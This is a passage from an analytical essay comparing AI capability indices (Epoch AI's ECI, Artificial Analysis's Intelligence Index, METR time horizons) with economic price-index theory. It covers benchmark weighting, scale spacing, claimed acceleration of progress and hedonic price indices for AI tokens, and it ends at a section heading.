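Benchmarks have no spending data to supply weights, as a price index does, but the fit still gives some benchmarks more influence than others. Epoch AI says that the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal.

When the tests' difficulties and slopes are already known, and a model's scores on different tests imply slightly different capabilities, the fitted capability is approximately a weighted average of the implied ones. Each test's weight is the square of αp(1 − p), where α is the test's slope and p is the model's expected score. The expression αp(1 − p) is the rate at which the expected score rises with capability.

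| Slope of the test | Model's expected score | Relative weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.006 |

Weighting tests by how much information they provide about a model's capability is a good way to estimate a single capability, if one exists, because a test on which a model scores 98 percent provides little information about how much better it could do. But these weights don't reflect how useful the tested skills are. If the questions in a coding test are all about equally hard and those in a medical test vary widely, scores around 50 percent rise more steeply with capability on the coding test. The coding test will therefore count for more among models that score in that range, even when a hospital is comparing them.

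The weights also differ from model to model, whereas a price index applies one set of weights to both periods it compares. Easy tests largely determine a weak model's estimated capability, and hard tests a strong model's. For example, a 2020 model's position on the scale might depend mostly on reading puzzles, and a 2026 model's on research mathematics. The gap between them then wouldn't measure progress in any fixed mix of skills.

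Influence on the scale also depends on which tests people have built. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They used each benchmark's overall score, so MMLU, with roughly 16,000 questions, counts as one observation, the same as a test with a hundred. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without changing the questions or answers. Jevons's unweighted average of price relatives has the same flaw, because listing white and brown bread separately makes bread count twice. Weighting by spending avoids this, because the spending on bread is divided between the two kinds. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions.

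Scores also depend on who ran the tests. When a model had several scores from different test set-ups, Ho and colleagues took the highest, which probably favours models that many people have tried to get the best out of. Developers may report only the benchmarks on which their models look good. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report a score whether or not it is flattering. These steps don't correct for developers training models to do well on the benchmarks themselves. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models trail the others.

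### When benchmarks agree

The choice of weights matters less if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (15 by another count on the same page), where every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73; a correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

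These correlations suggest a parallel with Hicks's composite commodity theorem, which lets us treat several goods as a single good if their prices always move in proportion. Every choice of weights then gives the same price index. Similarly, if all benchmarks ranked the models identically, every average of their scores with positive weights would give that same ranking. This parallel is an inference, not Epoch AI's argument. It is also weaker than the theorem, because benchmarks can rank the models identically and still put different distances between them.

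A correlation of 0.73 is well short of perfect agreement, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Suppose two tests cover three generations of models, with two models in each. Both tests rank every newer model above every older one, but they put the two models within each generation in opposite orders. The rank correlation is still 0.83. So the published correlations are good evidence that the weights hardly affect a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5, but much weaker evidence about comparisons between models released in the same month, which are the ones buyers usually need.

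The ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, but this is not very informative because Epoch AI calculates the index from them. One correlation is only 0.46, which is more informative because it shows that at least one benchmark ranks the models quite differently from the index.

### Weights on a list

By contrast, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, is a weighted average with stated weights. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability 25 percent each in version 5.0.1, of November 2026. Within them, a set of simulated office projects called AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15 percent, and a test of reading long professional documents has 5 percent.

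Readers can see and dispute these weights, which is harder with the ECI. But the company chooses them partly for reasons other than importance. In version 4.2, it doubled the share of tests with private questions or answers to 40 percent, so that developers would find it harder to game the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because models had saturated it.

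Changing the basket changes the level of the index. The Decoder reported that the top models reached 73 points before version 4.0 and only 50 after it. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026:

| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (version 4.1, June) | 50 (version 4.3, September) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (version 4.1.1, August) | 51 (version 4.3, September) |
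| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (version 4.3, September) | 57 (version 5, autumn) |

The first two models' scores fell over the summer because the tests changed, not because the models got worse. The change in tests may also explain the third model's higher score in the autumn. The figures come from the company's announcements of versions 4.1, 4.1.1 and 4.3, except the last score, which comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

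A price statistician would link versions 4.1 and 4.3 through models that have scores on both. Claude Opus 5 scored 12 points lower on the new version, and Claude Fable 5 scored 10 points lower. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56 on version 4.1, would get either 44 or 46 on version 4.3, depending on which of the two models is used as the link. Running the new tests on every old model avoids this choice, but it costs money and the old models must still be available. According to The Decoder, running version 4.0 on GPT-5.2 alone cost $2,322.

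The gap between two models can change as well. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* described its performance on the index as similar to that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.2, a day after the release, Astra was 4 points ahead. A few days later, Artificial Analysis reported a 6-point lead on version 4.3, in which it had replaced tests with a combined weight of only 15 percent. The 2-point increase is small on a 100-point scale, but it is half the gap on version 4.2.

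Stated weights also do not show how much each test contributes to a gap. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures among other things how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know the right one. Astra's rate was 51 percent and Sol's was 92 percent. This part of the test had a weight of only 5 percent, but the 41-point difference adds about 2 points to the index, a third of Astra's lead. AA-Briefcase had three times the weight, and Astra gained about 90 points there on an Elo scale, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. The company's current formula treats 2,000 Elo points as the full range from 0 to 100, so that gain adds only about 0.7 points to the index. With a range of 500 Elo points, it would have added 2.7. Choosing the range therefore changes the effective weights, much like choosing whether to price bread by the gram or the kilogram.

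### Weights from work

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, and chooses their weights more as economists do. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often each capability appears in a field's real tasks, using a classification of work activities. A test of routine work across business software has a weight of 35 percent in the strategy and operations index but only 5 percent in the law index.

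These indices serve the purpose Keynes had in mind when he proposed a separate price level for each inquiry. Their weights still differ from spending shares. Theil's thought experiment picks a random dollar of spending, whereas these weights are closer to picking a random task, and a task can be frequent without being worth much. A lawyer may answer fifty emails for every contract she reviews, though her clients pay mainly for the contracts. An index weighted by what employers pay for each kind of work would be closer to a price index, but it would require estimating how much of a salary goes to each task.

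Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on the mathematics tests as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The separate indices help a buyer who needs one skill, but a buyer who needs several still has to decide how to combine the scores.

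### Penalising uneven models

In any weighted average, a strong result on one test can make up for a weak one on another. Fares Fourati objected to this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He proposed replacing the arithmetic mean with generalised means, which penalise uneven results. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, a generalised mean is

M = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

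With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which Jevons used for prices, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more the weakest score counts.

| Scores on two tests | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| 100 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

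Fourati's measure averages the results over a chosen range of exponents, so it depends on that range but not on any single value of p.

Frisch objected to price indices that collapse when one price falls to zero, and the last row shows a similar problem. If a model scores 0 percent on FrontierMath, its geometric mean is zero however well it does on every other test. Uneven scores can also come from the tests rather than the model, since scores of 90 and 10 may show only that the second test is harder. A generalised mean therefore makes sense only once scores are comparable across tests, and making them comparable is as difficult as finding weights.

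The right exponent also depends on how people use the model. If a job requires both good code and a clear explanation in French, a model that can do only one is of little use, so a low p is appropriate. But a firm with separate coding and translation jobs can send each to a different model. If one model scores 90 on coding and 10 on translation, and another scores the reverse, the firm gets 90 on both. For that firm, even the arithmetic mean penalises uneven models too much.

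## How far apart two model generations are

A buyer choosing between two models only needs to know which one does the job better. But people also use capability indices to judge how big a step a new generation was, how fast AI is improving, and whether it has begun to improve faster, and a correct ranking is not enough for those judgments.

| Claim | What the scale has to get right |
| --- | --- |
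| Model B is better than model A | The order of the models |
| The gap from B to C is larger than the gap from A to B | The order of the gaps |
| Progress runs at 14 points a year | Equal steps along the whole scale, and a unit that means something |
| Progress has sped up | Equal steps along the whole scale |

Whether progress has sped up does not depend on the unit. An increase from 8 to 16 points a year would still be a doubling if Epoch AI multiplied every ECI value by three. But the comparison assumes that ten points represent the same improvement near the top of the scale as near the bottom. Comparing two gaps requires this assumption unless one gap contains the other. If model C is better than B and B is better than A, the gap from A to C is larger than the gap from A to B on any scale that ranks the models correctly.

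Points a year mean little to someone who doesn't know what a point is. Ho and colleagues suggest counting in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", since many researchers have used both models. OpenAI's o1-mini was 0.53 of a jump better than GPT-4 on their scale, and 0.44 in Epoch AI's data from September 2026. A jump is a more familiar unit, but using it doesn't establish that the first half of a jump is as large an improvement as the second.

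### Where the spacing comes from

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argued that no existing measure of AI can support claims about rates or speed-ups. Applied to the ECI, his argument has four premises:

1. Such claims need a scale on which equal distances are equal differences in capability.
2. The ECI's spacing comes from its link function, the assumed curve that turns a distance on the capability scale into an expected score.
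3. It is doubtful that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its difficulty and slope, and without that assumption the scores determine only the order of the models.
4. Even a well-spaced scale of success on tests need not be a well-spaced scale of capability.

Therefore a trend in ECI points cannot show how fast capability is growing, or whether its growth has sped up.

To see how much the link function matters, suppose models A, B and C come out a year apart and score 20, 50 and 80 percent on the same benchmark. The ECI's link function is the logistic curve, which is symmetrical. Two lopsided S-shaped curves would also fit: exp(−e^(−x)), which approaches 100 percent slowly, and 1 − exp(−e^x), which rises slowly from 0.

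| | Score | Logistic | Slow near 100% | Slow near 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of A | 20% | −1.39 | −0.48 | −1.50 |
| Position of B | 50% | 0.00 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Position of C | 80% | 1.39 | 1.50 | 0.48 |
| Gap from A to B | | 1.39 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Gap from B to C | | 1.39 | 1.13 | 0.84 |

All three curves fit the scores exactly and rank the models in the same order. But progress in the second year was as fast as in the first according to the logistic curve, 35 percent faster according to the next, and 26 percent slower according to the last.

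IQ scores have a similar weakness. The classical method ranks people and then assigns scores that follow a bell curve. The method itself makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145.

Having many benchmarks helps only if they share a curve. With the logistic curve, going from 50 to 73 percent must be the same gain in capability as going from 88 to 95 percent, on every benchmark. Lewis accepts that this assumption makes it possible to separate progress in models from changes in the tests. Without it, we could replace every capability C by e^C and redraw each benchmark's curve so that all the expected scores stay the same. Capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 would become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The new scale would fit the scores equally well and rank the models in the same order, but the second gap would be larger than the first.

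Lewis concedes that the choice among ordinary link functions mostly affects small differences, such as the gap between a model and its minor update. Over a long period, the shape of the curve probably matters less than in the table. Once models score near the top of one benchmark, they move to the bottom of the next. A curve that stretches the upper half of one test does the same to the next, so the errors recur instead of accumulating. The long-run trend would bend only if the curves of newer benchmarks differed systematically from those of older ones.

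If all benchmarks had the same slope, each unit of capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same number on every question. The gap between two models would then have a definite meaning, much like a gap in chess ratings, but it would only describe how well they answer questions. Lewis points out that the best chess programs never lose to people, largely because they never blunder. Few people would call these programs infinitely better at chess, even though their odds of winning are practically infinite.

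He seems right, although the objection also applies to measures that people find useful. Real income measures what people buy, but not how much better off they feel. An index of test success can also be useful if people interpret it only as a measure of test success.

### The same problem in schools

Test designers face this difficulty when they measure children's progress over several school years. Eight-year-olds and twelve-year-olds take different tests, so the designers put both tests on one scale by using questions that appear on both or pupils who take both. This is called vertical scaling.

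Suppose the average score on an easy test is 50 percent at age 8 and 73 percent at age 10. On a harder test, it is 27 percent at age 10 and 50 percent at age 12. If both tests have logistic curves with a slope of 1, children gain one unit in each two-year period. If the harder test has a slope of 2, they gain one unit and then half a unit, so they appear to slow down. If its slope is 0.5, they gain one unit and then two.

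According to Lewis, the vertical scaling methods used in practice disagree in this way, and there is little evidence for which is right. Test designers tend to have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI is based on far fewer scores. But researchers can run an old model on a new benchmark as long as the model remains available, whereas nobody can go back and give a twelve-year-old the harder test at age eight.

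### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. It uses the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines and tried 5,000 dates for the break where they meet. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 1.85, with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

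When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines did better than a single line in 80 to 90 percent of the samples, depending on the criterion. This is good evidence that the slope of the ECI trend changes, but 17 models are too few to measure the size of the change precisely.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then compared four measures. It judged each candidate trend mainly by how well a fit to earlier data predicted the following six months. On three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to other models. These measures were the ECI, the logarithm of the research organisation METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models brought a jump, followed by growth two to three times as fast. With data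 to September 2026, Epoch AI put the ECI trends at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

A jump may explain why the earlier analysis placed the break in April, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The analysis fitted two lines that have to meet, which cannot show a jump, so the closest fit starts the steeper line before the jump happens.

Epoch AI also checked that more frequent releases didn't cause the result, by filling in the days between record-setting models with a straight line. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It has models write code with only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting Epoch AI thinks recent training has not targeted. WeirdML also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

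Lewis has a rival explanation. Many new benchmarks also appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are especially good at. Adding them would weight the scale of "general" capability towards what the new models do best. As evidence, he finds that the average slope of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards is about 1.5 times that of older ones.

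The index counts a given rise in score on a steeper test as a smaller rise in capability, so a steeper slope alone does not create a false speed-up, but underestimating the slope does. The ECI's penalty on extreme values pulls slopes towards zero, and when Lewis removed it, the newer benchmarks' slopes were about twice the older ones'. If 2 is the right ratio and the index uses 1.5, gaps measured on newer benchmarks are a third too large. Correcting for that would reduce the speed-up from 85 percent to roughly 39 percent. This rough calculation suggests that the penalty cannot explain the whole speed-up. The tilt towards reasoning could explain more of it, but nobody has measured how much.

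Several tests could help decide between the two explanations:

- Researchers could run models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of questions with a wide range of difficulty. If the trend still bends, new benchmarks are not the cause. WeirdML comes closest to this, but both sides can explain its result.
- They could estimate the newer benchmarks' slopes from non-reasoning models alone. If the slopes are just as steep, the tests separate all models sharply. If they are steep only when reasoning models are included, Lewis's explanation gains support.
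- They could fit an index without mathematics and coding. A speed-up there would be the best evidence that progress became faster in general.

Both sides can agree that models began to improve faster on mathematics and coding tests. Epoch AI itself cautions that these fields are natural targets for training because a computer can easily check the answers, and that progress in other skills may not have sped up. A speed-up in mathematics and coding seems well supported, but a general one does not yet.

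People already use benchmark trends to judge AI progress. Globaia reports that in November 2026 METR used a trend from Anthropic's own version of the ECI to judge that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR added that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon is an attempt at a natural unit. METR finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, and then fits

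probability of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the person's time and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task it should complete half the time. This is the ECI's curve with log t as the difficulty. The difficulties therefore come from people's working times and not from the models' scores. The horizon also has a true zero and a unit that everyone understands.

Lewis objects that measuring capability in minutes gives absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. That difference of 426 minutes would make a single version update a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He acknowledges that the estimates are very uncertain for horizons this long. With the horizon for 80 percent success, the update is only 40 percent as large as everything before it, which is still hard to believe.

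Changing the unit can reverse which of two gaps is larger. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predict the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). Their fit gives a horizon of exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, where C is the capability estimate.

| Model | Capability | Implied time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

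The step from o1 to GPT-5 is about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to o1 when measured in capability units, but three times as large when measured in minutes.

One reply to Lewis is that time horizons should be compared by ratio rather than by difference. The horizon grew 2.5-fold from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. It had also grown 2.5-fold from Opus 4.1 to 4.5, from 114 to 289 minutes, in the METR data that Epoch AI used, which came from an earlier version of the tests. The ECI rose by 5.5 points in the earlier step and 5.0 in the later one. Counted in doublings, neither update is far larger than all the growth before it. The close match between the two ratios may be partly luck, because the 289-minute estimate had an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

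Lewis himself gives a reason to prefer ratios. Differences in skill seem to multiply the time a task takes. On tasks from METR's own code, METR's staff were about ten times as fast as the outside programmers it hired. If METR had timed people who worked half as fast, every horizon would have doubled, but the ratios between models would have stayed the same.

The agreement between the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon is still weaker evidence than it seems. Both come from logistic curves fitted to success rates, and Lewis finds that each extra 6 percentage points on METR's tasks adds about one doubling of the horizon. METR's task set joins short tasks to much longer ones. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90 to 95 percent, its success rate on a task with ten such steps rises from about 35 to 60 percent. Long tasks should therefore separate models more sharply. Lewis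 finds that the trend bends roughly where models already solve nearly all the short tasks, so the speed-up in METR's data, too, may come from joining tests.

Minutes can still be the right unit for some purposes. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a task that takes 12 hours may be worth more than twice as much as one that takes 5. But a model that succeeds on half of eight-hour test tasks can't necessarily do a day's work, which may be messier and harder to check than the tests.

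### A result that holds on several scales

Some conclusions do not depend much on the spacing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compares the best model tested in each academic paper on AI, in medicine, law, coding and other fields, with the best model on the market at the time. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 ECI points, and it was widening by about 4.07 points a year.

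Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the analysis with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The median gap remained positive and kept widening on every scale, whatever delay they assumed between testing a model and publishing the paper.

A scale only has to rank the models correctly to show that the typical paper tested a model worse than the best available. Showing that this gap widened normally also requires equal steps on the scale to represent equal differences in capability, but part of the widening can be shown from the ranking alone. GPT-4 was the most common choice from early 2024 until the third quarter of 2025, while better models kept appearing. For papers that tested GPT-4, the gap therefore grew on any scale that ranks the models correctly.

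The size of the gap is much less certain. The median is 3.83 points if the assumed delay is a year and 14.84 if there is no delay, and it is only 3.52 among the 746 papers that state when they tested the model. Calling 10.45 points almost one generation is also imprecise, because Gringras and Salahshoor set a generation at 12 points by averaging four updates that ranged from 9.92 points (Claude 3 to 3.5 Sonnet) to 16.30 (Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4).

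### What stands behind a growth rate

Like the gap between two model generations, real GDP growth has no unique size, since it depends on whether the statistician uses the earlier or the later year's prices. But people bought things at both years' prices, which is a reason to take both growth rates seriously and to expect a sensible answer to lie between them. For AI models, we have no purchases that would show whether the step from o1 to GPT-5 was half as large as the one before it or three times as large.

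Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) accepts that an acceleration in the ECI would be easier to interpret if the index translated directly into real-world effects, and suggests that an extra point at the frontier might correspond to some amount of revenue. Revenue comes from purchases, and it has grown faster each year. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

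However, total revenue can speed up without any company growing faster. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold if Anthropic starts with a tenth of it, but 6.8-fold if Anthropic starts with half. Revenue is also price times quantity, so measuring how much more customers received requires deflating it with a price index for AI.

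## A price index for AI services

Suppose businesses spend four times as much on AI models this year as last year. If prices fell by 7 percent, they bought 4.3 times as much, and if prices fell by 40 percent, they bought 6.7 times as much. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds both rates in the same market over the same months. The 7 percent rate follows each model's own price, while the 40 percent rate adjusts for how capable the models are.

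### What the official figures miss

AI companies mostly charge by the token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long. A customer's software sends text to a model through an application programming interface (API), and the customer pays for the tokens in that text and in the model's reply.

Developers tend to sell a new model at about the price of the one it surpasses and to leave the old model's price unchanged. A matched-model index therefore misses most of the improvement, as it did with Intel's chips.

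Official statisticians still rely on matched models for software. Zhu, citing a 2026 Federal Reserve note on software inflation by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes no hedonic adjustment to software in the consumer price index. According to *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), BEA's software deflator combines matched models with input costs.

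How much this distorts GDP depends on who buys the service. When a law firm pays for tokens to draft contracts, GDP includes the contracts but not the tokens. A deflator that misses a fall in token prices then understates the AI industry's real output and overstates the law firm's by about the same amount. Total GDP is wrong only if the buyers are households or foreigners, or if the purchase counts as investment. Bontadini and colleagues think API sales go almost entirely to businesses, but argue that many of these payments are in substance rent for capital. The 2025 international rules count software licences of a year or more as investment, even when the software runs in the cloud, but treat pay-per-use access to a model as a running cost.

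### Why not divide by the score?

Bontadini and colleagues built a trial index from the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026. They estimate that token prices fell by 24.5 percent a year. To adjust for quality, they divide each price by the model's ECI and report a fall of 38.5 percent a year.

Dividing a price by a capability score requires a scale with a true zero, which the ECI lacks. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scores 150. Dividing by these scores takes about 7 percent a year off the price. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the models would still be 24 points apart, but dividing by 26 and 50 would take about 24 percent a year off the price.

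The reported figures also don't seem to follow from the published scores. The gap between 24.5 and 38.5 percent would require the ECI to grow about 23 percent a year, three times as fast as it grew from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Bontadini and colleagues call the index a proof of concept, and the 38.5 percent figure needs checking before anyone uses it as a deflator.

### Pricing capability by regression

A hedonic regression needs only differences in capability. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. Each price is for a million tokens, with three input tokens for every output token.

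The capability scale comes from 4,605 scores that 782 models achieved on 64 benchmarks. For a model with capability θ and a benchmark with difficulty d and slope a, Zhu assumes

logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error, where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

This is the ECI's S-shaped curve inverted, but the errors are now measured on the logit scale, where a rise from 98 to 99 percent is as large as one from 50 to 67 percent. An old benchmark on which a strong model scores 98 percent has almost no influence on that model's ECI, but on Zhu's scale it counts as much as a harder test with the same slope.

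Ten anchor benchmarks link older models to newer ones. Each has at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still distinguishes between models released after that date. Zhu fits these ten first, then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. The resulting scale ranks 504 models much as the ECI does, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

For the 500 models with both a capability estimate and a usable price, Zhu then fits

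ln pᵢₜ = α + βθᵢ + δₜ + eᵢₜ

where pᵢₜ is the price of listing i in month t, θᵢ is the capability of the model, and δₜ is the month effect that gives the index. The coefficient β is the price gradient, which measures how much more a more capable model costs at a given time. Adding 100 to every θ changes only α, and doubling every θ halves β, so neither affects the index. Zhu refits the regression over 13 months at a time, takes the change between the last two months, and chains these changes together. This lets the price of capability change over time.

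From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell by about 40 percent a year (0.51 in logarithms), with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent (0.11 to 0.89). Matched-model indices fell by 7 percent (0.07).

### A fall that comes entirely from capability

The regression allows an exact split of each month's change:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

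Over the whole period, the price term is +0.07 a year and the quality term is −0.58. The average model on sale became slightly more expensive but 1.46 standard deviations more capable. The median price gradient was 0.56, so if two models were on sale at the same time and one was a standard deviation more capable, it cost about 1.75 times as much. The entire estimated fall therefore depends on the capability gain and the price gradient used to value it.

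The fall also came in steps, with half of the total in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the price data in February, and OpenAI's small, cheap models GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered in September. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the fall in those months. The index then changed by only +0.05 between January and July 2026, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. The average fall of 40 percent a year therefore combines a steep fall in 2025 with no clear change in 2026, so it would be a poor forecast for 2027.

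The size of the fall also depends on how Zhu handles errors in the capability estimates. The main index uses 20 random draws of each model's capability from the range its scores allow. Because the draws ignore price, they make the gradient between capability and price too flat. Treating every estimate as exact gives a fall of 0.89. A compromise, regression calibration, pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered in the same month, and gives 0.75. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right for these data. The one he used for the main index gives the slowest fall, but he chose it before estimating anything, so the result didn't influence his choice.

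### The same ranking, less than half the fall

Zhu checked the anchors for contamination, which occurs when developers train models on a benchmark's questions. He tested whether models with the same estimated capability but different release years scored differently on a benchmark. Six of the nine anchors he could test this way showed such differences: MMLU, WinoGrande, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (common sense) and ARC (school science). These differences are consistent with contamination but do not prove it, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

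Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The old and new scales rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the price index changes a great deal:

| Treatment of error in capability | Annual fall, all ten anchors | Annual fall, without the six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draws (main index) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
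| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The price falls are in logarithms, and a negative figure means prices rose. In the last row, prices fall by 59 percent a year with all ten anchors and by 32 percent a year without the six.

Removing the anchors cannot change the models' prices, and it hardly changed the average gain in capability, which went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. But it cut the median price gradient from 1.00 to 0.48, so the index put less than half the value on each unit of capability. An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in the ranking:

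| Model | On sale | Price | Capability, scale 1 | Capability, scale 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Month 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Month 1 | $4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | Month 2 | $4 | 2 | 2 |

On scale 1, each unit of capability multiplies the price by 4 in month 1, so a model as good as C would have cost $16. C costs $4, a fall of 75 percent. On scale 2, every 1.5 units multiply the price by 4, so a model as good as C would have cost $6.35, and the fall to $4 is 37 percent. Both scales rank C above B and B above A.

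Zhu's audit measures how much Lewis's doubts about the distances between models can matter. The choice of anchors is unimportant for picking the best model, as the correlation of 0.998 suggests, but it affects the price index more than the choice between the main index and regression calibration does. It can even change the direction of a trend. With all ten anchors, the gradient fell from 1.24 to 0.63 over the period when Zhu took the estimates as exact. Without the six, it rose from 0.27 to 0.49.

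The smaller set of anchors is not obviously better. Zhu had planned a different main test, which compared models released before and after each benchmark's publication. Only three anchors had enough earlier models for this test: WeirdML, METR's time horizons and a set of mock competition mathematics problems. The test flagged all three, and they are among the four anchors that remain after the six are removed. The fall without the six therefore shows how sensitive the index is to the choice of anchors, but is not necessarily more accurate.

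A regression that let price follow any rising curve, instead of a straight line, might be less sensitive, because it would use only the order of the models wherever old and new ones overlap in capability. In Zhu's data, the overlap between neighbouring months never falls below about 90 percent. This regression would not help with the few models that are better than everything before them, which are the ones whose improvement people most want to measure. In the invented example, nobody sold anything as good as C in month 1, so C's earlier price has to come from extending a straight line. If an equally good model had been on sale then, the two could have been compared directly on either scale.

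Zhu reports that Makridis and Brynjolfsson have proposed experimental official statistics that use benchmark scores to adjust software prices. Their *Counting AI* (2026) is a plan for bringing AI into the US national statistics. The audit doesn't rule out such a series, because the hedonic index falls faster than the matched-model index in the central estimate of all six versions. But without the six anchors, the intervals no longer exclude the two falling equally fast. Zhu recommends that any agency publish the range across methods and test the distances on its scale as well as the ranking. It seems an agency should do at least this much before using such an index to calculate real output.

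### List prices and missing weights

The index uses list prices, although large customers often negotiate discounts. Actual prices fell faster than the index if those discounts grew, or more slowly if they shrank.

The index also has no spending weights. Zhu could check the effect of weighting only for 56 models with 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. For these, the unweighted hedonic index fell by 1.94 in logarithms and the token-weighted index by 3.07. Both falls are so much larger than 0.51 that the 56 models can't be typical of the market. Weighting by tokens also differs from weighting by spending, because a million tokens from a cheap model count as much as a million from an expensive one.

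Eighteen months is a short period for such an uneven decline. Starting one month later, after the step in February 2025, reduces the annual fall from 0.51 to 0.43. The paper's first version included August 2026 and reported an annual fall of 0.73. August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages, which listed a different set of models. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero. Zhu therefore ended the period in July, overriding a test he had set in advance. His reason is convincing, but he made the decision after seeing the result.

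The first version also reported a result for the price per completed task, which Zhu has withdrawn. He had multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a fixed set of tasks. Artificial Analysis had measured those token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and two-thirds of the observations were for earlier months, so he applied the 2026 counts to them. In the new version, one series rises by 0.79 a year and another falls by 0.48, and every interval includes zero.

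This leaves a gap, because customers want finished work, not tokens. In an example from Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden*, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much. An index of token prices without a quality adjustment would have risen steeply even though the same result had become much cheaper. Such an index can also fall while the same result becomes more expensive, if a model with cheaper tokens uses many more of them.

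### The cheapest way to reach a score

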